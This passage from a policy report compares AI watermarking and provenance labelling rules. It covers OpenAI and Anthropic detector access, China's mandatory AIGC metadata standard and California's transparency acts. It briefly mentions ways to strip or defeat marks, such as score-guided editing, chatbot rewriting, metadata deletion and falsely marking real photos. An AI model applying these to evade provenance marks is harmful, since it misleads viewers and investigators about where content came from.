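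The suspicion about surveillance is even harder to settle. Anthropic states that the watermark contains nothing that could identify a user or organisation, and the published method includes no such information. But a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a passage by checking which key matched, without adding anything to the text. Outsiders could not test whether a company was doing this or using one key for everybody. Anthropic's denial may well be true, but only someone who can inspect how it manages its keys could confirm it.

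Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish matched samples of text with and without the watermark, along with the settings they use. They also want detectors to report a score instead of a yes or no. They argue that this evidence would be cheap to produce, so companies are choosing not to publish it. No company can close the other gaps alone, because there is no agreed common test and there are no accredited auditors to inspect the watermark keys.

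OpenAI's October plan allows some outside testing. Developers can turn the watermark on or off for certain models, so they can compare the quality of text with and without it. Claude's users cannot do this. Approved researchers can also run OpenAI's detector, though it reports only whether it has found a watermark.

In December the public still could not use either company's text detector. OpenAI considered applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Anthropic had promised a detection service in August, but it remained in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that had to check their own output. Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people had no way to test for the mark. Anyone could, however, check images and audio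 for OpenAI's marks, or files for Claude's Content Credentials.

Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

OpenAI said it kept the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The example of the essays shows that this risk is real. But the code entitles schools, among other organisations, to apply for access, and a false accusation can do as much harm in a school as anywhere else. Restricting the detector makes more sense if the people who get access also learn how often it is wrong.

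Security is another reason for caution, since a public detector can help people remove the mark, as happened with the music watermarks of 2000. A detector that gives a score would help them more than one that answers yes or no, because they could see whether each edit had weakened the mark. The code recommends limiting the number of queries, which would slow such attacks. Limits would do little to stop people from asking another chatbot to rewrite the passage, which is simpler and requires no detector.

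Under the code, national authorities can ask a signatory for its compliance documents and for access to its marking and detection systems. They could therefore investigate some of the claims that outside researchers cannot, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

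## 2024–2026: Marking rules in China and California

The EU's code gives companies until February 2027 to find a way to read each other's watermarks. China and California also needed marks that many companies could read. The Chinese government wrote the format and made it compulsory, while California's legislature referred to whatever specifications the industry had widely adopted, without naming any.

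### A standard from the regulator

On 14 March 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, which set out who must label what. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the labels. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

Chinese standards labeled "GB" are mandatory, and those labeled "GB/T" are recommended. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a mandatory standard has almost the same authority as a law. A company therefore can't use another format by proving that it works equally well, as a manufacturer can under the EU's New Approach.

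China's internet regulator, acting under its Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cybersecurity and Informatization Commission, proposed the standard and manages it. The market regulator and a national technical committee on cybersecurity finalised the text, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The translated foreword lists no companies, so it doesn't show how much Chinese AI developers shaped the standard.

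The regulator released drafts of both documents for comment in September 2024 and published the final standard less than six months later, on 28 February 2025. Companies then had six months to implement it in their products. The EU's code took longer and left the hardest questions open. But the Chinese standard was also easier to write, because it prescribes ordinary metadata and visible labels and does not try to make watermarks interoperable.

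### What the labels contain

The visible label must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised", though a superscript "AI" is enough for text. An image needs the label at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as high as its shortest side. A video must show the label for at least two seconds, starting with the first frame. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

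The hidden label is a short record in the file's metadata under the keyword "AIGC". When a company's image generator makes a picture, the company records that AI made it, along with the company's name or code and a unique number for the picture. If a user posts the picture on a social media platform, the platform adds its name and its own number for the post. A file may hold only one such record, and the record has room for only one distributor, so it cannot preserve a full editing history as Content Credentials can.

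Under the measures, what a platform must do depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it does not, but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must say that this may be so.
- If there is no hidden label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

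The standard provides a code for each case, and the platform writes that code into the metadata. App stores must also check whether an app offers AI generation and whether it meets the labelling requirements, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

A Chinese platform must therefore still check content that has no mark. This catches some content that a rule based only on marks would miss, but it makes platforms rely on software that guesses whether AI made something. The standard sets no minimum confidence for labeling someone's photograph as suspected AI content.

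The hidden label is also weak because, like other metadata, it is easy to delete or lose, and anyone can add a false one. The measures ban malicious removal and forgery, but a platform cannot detect a label that has already been removed or lost. The standard reserves a field for a digital signature and permits watermarks, but it requires neither.

The standard was ready on time, but that does not show how well platforms apply it. Indicator's audits don't show this either, because they did not cover platforms inside China, such as Weibo or Douyin. The rules also require little evidence of accuracy. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither China nor the EU requires anyone to test whether detection works equally well across languages and groups of people.

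### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California AI Transparency Act (*Senate Bill No. 942*, 2024) on 19 September 2024. It required developers whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, giving the names of the developer and the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It also required them to let users add a visible label and to provide a free tool for checking whether their system had made a file. Unlike the Chinese and European rules, the act does not require marks in text.

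The hidden disclosure had to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards" and, where technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". It is hard to meet both conditions with a single technique because the most widely accepted standard is for signed metadata, which people can remove, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes. A developer may therefore need to add a watermark.

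In October 2025, California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for platforms, for websites that offer AI models for download, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices. It also moved the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* cites two lawyers who wrote that the new date was meant to match the EU's. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that the delay gave companies more time to prepare.

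These are the dates after a further amendment in September 2026:

| Who | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers with over a million monthly users | Mark output and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Smaller AI developers | The same | 30 September 2026 |
| Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect, display and preserve data about origin | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites offering AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer models that leave out the disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
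| Makers of recording devices | Mark recordings by default, on devices first produced from that date | 1 January 2028 |

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a full year would cost a company $1.825 million. That might alarm a small developer but is a minor expense for a large platform. In the threat formula, d is low unless courts count each unmarked file as a violation.

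### Which specifications count?

A platform only has to look for data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The 2025 act defined sixteen terms, but neither "widely adopted" nor "established standards-setting body". It did not require any agency to publish a list of qualifying specifications. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, so a judge would probably decide whether a specification qualified, and only after a dispute arose.

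Content Credentials are the obvious candidate. Before the act took effect, Senator Josh Becker, who wrote it, told the public broadcaster KQED that people could check files with a verifier such as C2PA's. A reluctant platform could still argue that C2PA, founded in 2021, is not an "established" standards body, but that argument would be much weaker once ISO had published the format as an international standard. The IPTC's metadata, which Meta has used to mark AI images, may also qualify, in which case a platform might have to read both.

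Companies haven't agreed on a common watermark design or detector, so a platform in California probably doesn't have to look for Google's SynthID or any other watermark. If someone posts a screenshot of a marked image, the metadata is gone and the platform has nothing it must detect, even if the watermark survives.

If no specification qualified, platforms would have almost no obligations. The same is true of device makers, who must comply only as far as this is technically feasible and "compliant with" such specifications. The 2024 act would still require AI developers to mark their output and provide a checking tool.

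California's wording resembles section 512(i) of the copyright law, but it gives the companies it binds much less power to block a standard. Section 512(i) requires online services to agree to the standard, whereas a California prosecutor would need evidence only that a standard is used and that a standards body has approved it, even if a particular platform had stayed away from the talks. If enough AI developers and camera makers used a format, it could become widely adopted without help from social media companies.

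Platforms still have some influence, because their own use counts towards wide adoption and because Google and Meta help to run C2PA. The bigger difference is that companies had already written and deployed a metadata specification when California passed the platform rule. For watermarks, California has no fallback and no deadline for agreement, and a platform that wants to avoid the cost has little reason to help create a standard.

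### Making the two acts fit together

The 2024 and 2025 acts did not quite match. Becker, who wrote the 2024 act, argued in an April 2026 California Legislature analysis that it did not require developers to use marks interoperable with widely adopted standards, whereas the platforms' duty to read marks covered only those that complied with such standards. A developer might therefore comply by using a mark that no platform had to recognise. The 2024 act did mention "widely accepted industry standards", so Becker's reading shows how little certainty such a phrase provides.

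Newsom signed Becker's SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), developers' disclosures must now comply or be interoperable with widely recognised industry standards. The act also redefines "provenance data" as information in a format that complies or works with widely adopted specifications from a standards body. These changes bring developers' marks closer to what platforms must read, but they also make more of the law depend on a phrase that has not yet been tested in court.

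SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, partly to reach people who download and modify open models. To make compliance easier, it lets developers rely on another company's checking tool. It also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California had warned that if someone uses an AI voice because of a condition such as ALS, marking their speech could reveal the disability and make their own words seem synthetic.

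Developers no longer have to offer a visible label, the part of the scheme closest to China's. Becker argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything unlabelled is real. One supporter, ForensicVB, warned that people who trade images of child sexual abuse were labelling real images as AI-generated so that investigators would give them less attention. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy replied that a visible label is the quickest way for most people to learn where something came from. Both arguments have force, and the right answer may depend on whether the label is meant for investigators or ordinary viewers. But users could choose whether to apply this label, so it would have done little to help ordinary viewers, because a person trying to deceive them would not have switched it on.

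Hidden marks can also mislead. According to a California Legislature analysis from June 2026, someone could feed a genuine photograph into an AI system and get it back almost unchanged, but with a watermark that makes it look fake. Newsom signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day he signed SB 1000, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), but that ban does not deal with watermarks on genuine pictures.

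The technology industry's position changed as the law came closer to taking effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that TechNet and other trade associations opposed the original bill in 2024. TechNet also led the opposition to AB 853 in 2025. By June 2026 it supported SB 1000, provided some amendments were made, and the bill had no registered opponents. This fits the theory that companies want clearer standards once a duty is certain to apply. However, SB 1000 also dropped a visible-label rule that TechNet called "unfeasible", which gave companies a more immediate reason to support it.

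### Federal pressure and early compliance

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's marking rules took effect in August 2026. In October 2026 WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) still described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance".

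The June 2026 analysis also reports that legal challenges had blocked two California laws from 2024 on election deepfakes. Those laws restricted what people could distribute or made platforms police it, so the challenges are weak evidence of how courts would treat a rule about technical marks. If a court struck down one part of the marking rules, a clause in AB 853 would keep the rest in force.

Early compliance was patchy. Two weeks after the law took effect, Gonzalez (2026) reported missing detectors in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*. Indicator and WITNESS also found detectors missing. Piedmont Exedra asked Meta and Google whether they were complying, but neither answered. SB 1000 may help, because a developer without a detector can now send people to a suitable one run by someone else.

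California's platform duties have not started yet. They are narrower than the task in Indicator's tests, because platforms do not have to label an image that arrives without provenance data in a standard format.

### Speed, adaptation and surveillance

Because China requires every generator to write the same fields, a platform needs only one reader for the hidden label, and nobody can delay the duty by arguing that the format isn't popular enough. But the mark the government chose is easy to remove, and the government must revise the standard to require anything stronger. A company that sells worldwide may also have to support the Chinese format alongside Content Credentials.

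Requiring a particular watermark in 2025 might have been worse, though, because a government could have mandated a flawed technique. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues report that common text watermarks become almost undetectable after translation. They also cite a test of audio watermarks in 25 languages in which, after certain alterations to the audio, detectors wrongly found a watermark more often in women's speech than in men's.

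The Chinese label can also help the authorities trace people. It has no field for the user's name, but an AI company can match the picture's unique number with its account records. Under the measures, a company may supply content without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling the content. The company must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. Such records would help the authorities identify someone who committed fraud, but also someone who mocked an official.

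California's disclosure also contains a unique identifier, so the risk isn't limited to standards written by governments. SB 1000 limits what a developer may learn about people who use its checking tool and generally bars the tool from revealing personal information found in a file, but it doesn't remove the identifier. Privacy therefore depends largely on what account records a developer keeps and how easily the authorities can demand them.

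Because California's act refers to industry standards, its requirements can in principle change without a new law. If C2PA improves its format, the duty can extend to the new version once it is widely used. The legislature still had to amend the act in each of the two years after passing it, partly because its references to standards were inconsistent with one another. As long as there is no common watermark standard, the platform rule requires almost nothing for files that have lost their metadata.

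Europe could fill that gap. The leaders of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules said California's act played "an instrumental role" in their work, according to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). If the code's signatories agree on a way to query each other's watermark detectors, and a standards body adopts it, California's platforms might have to use it too.
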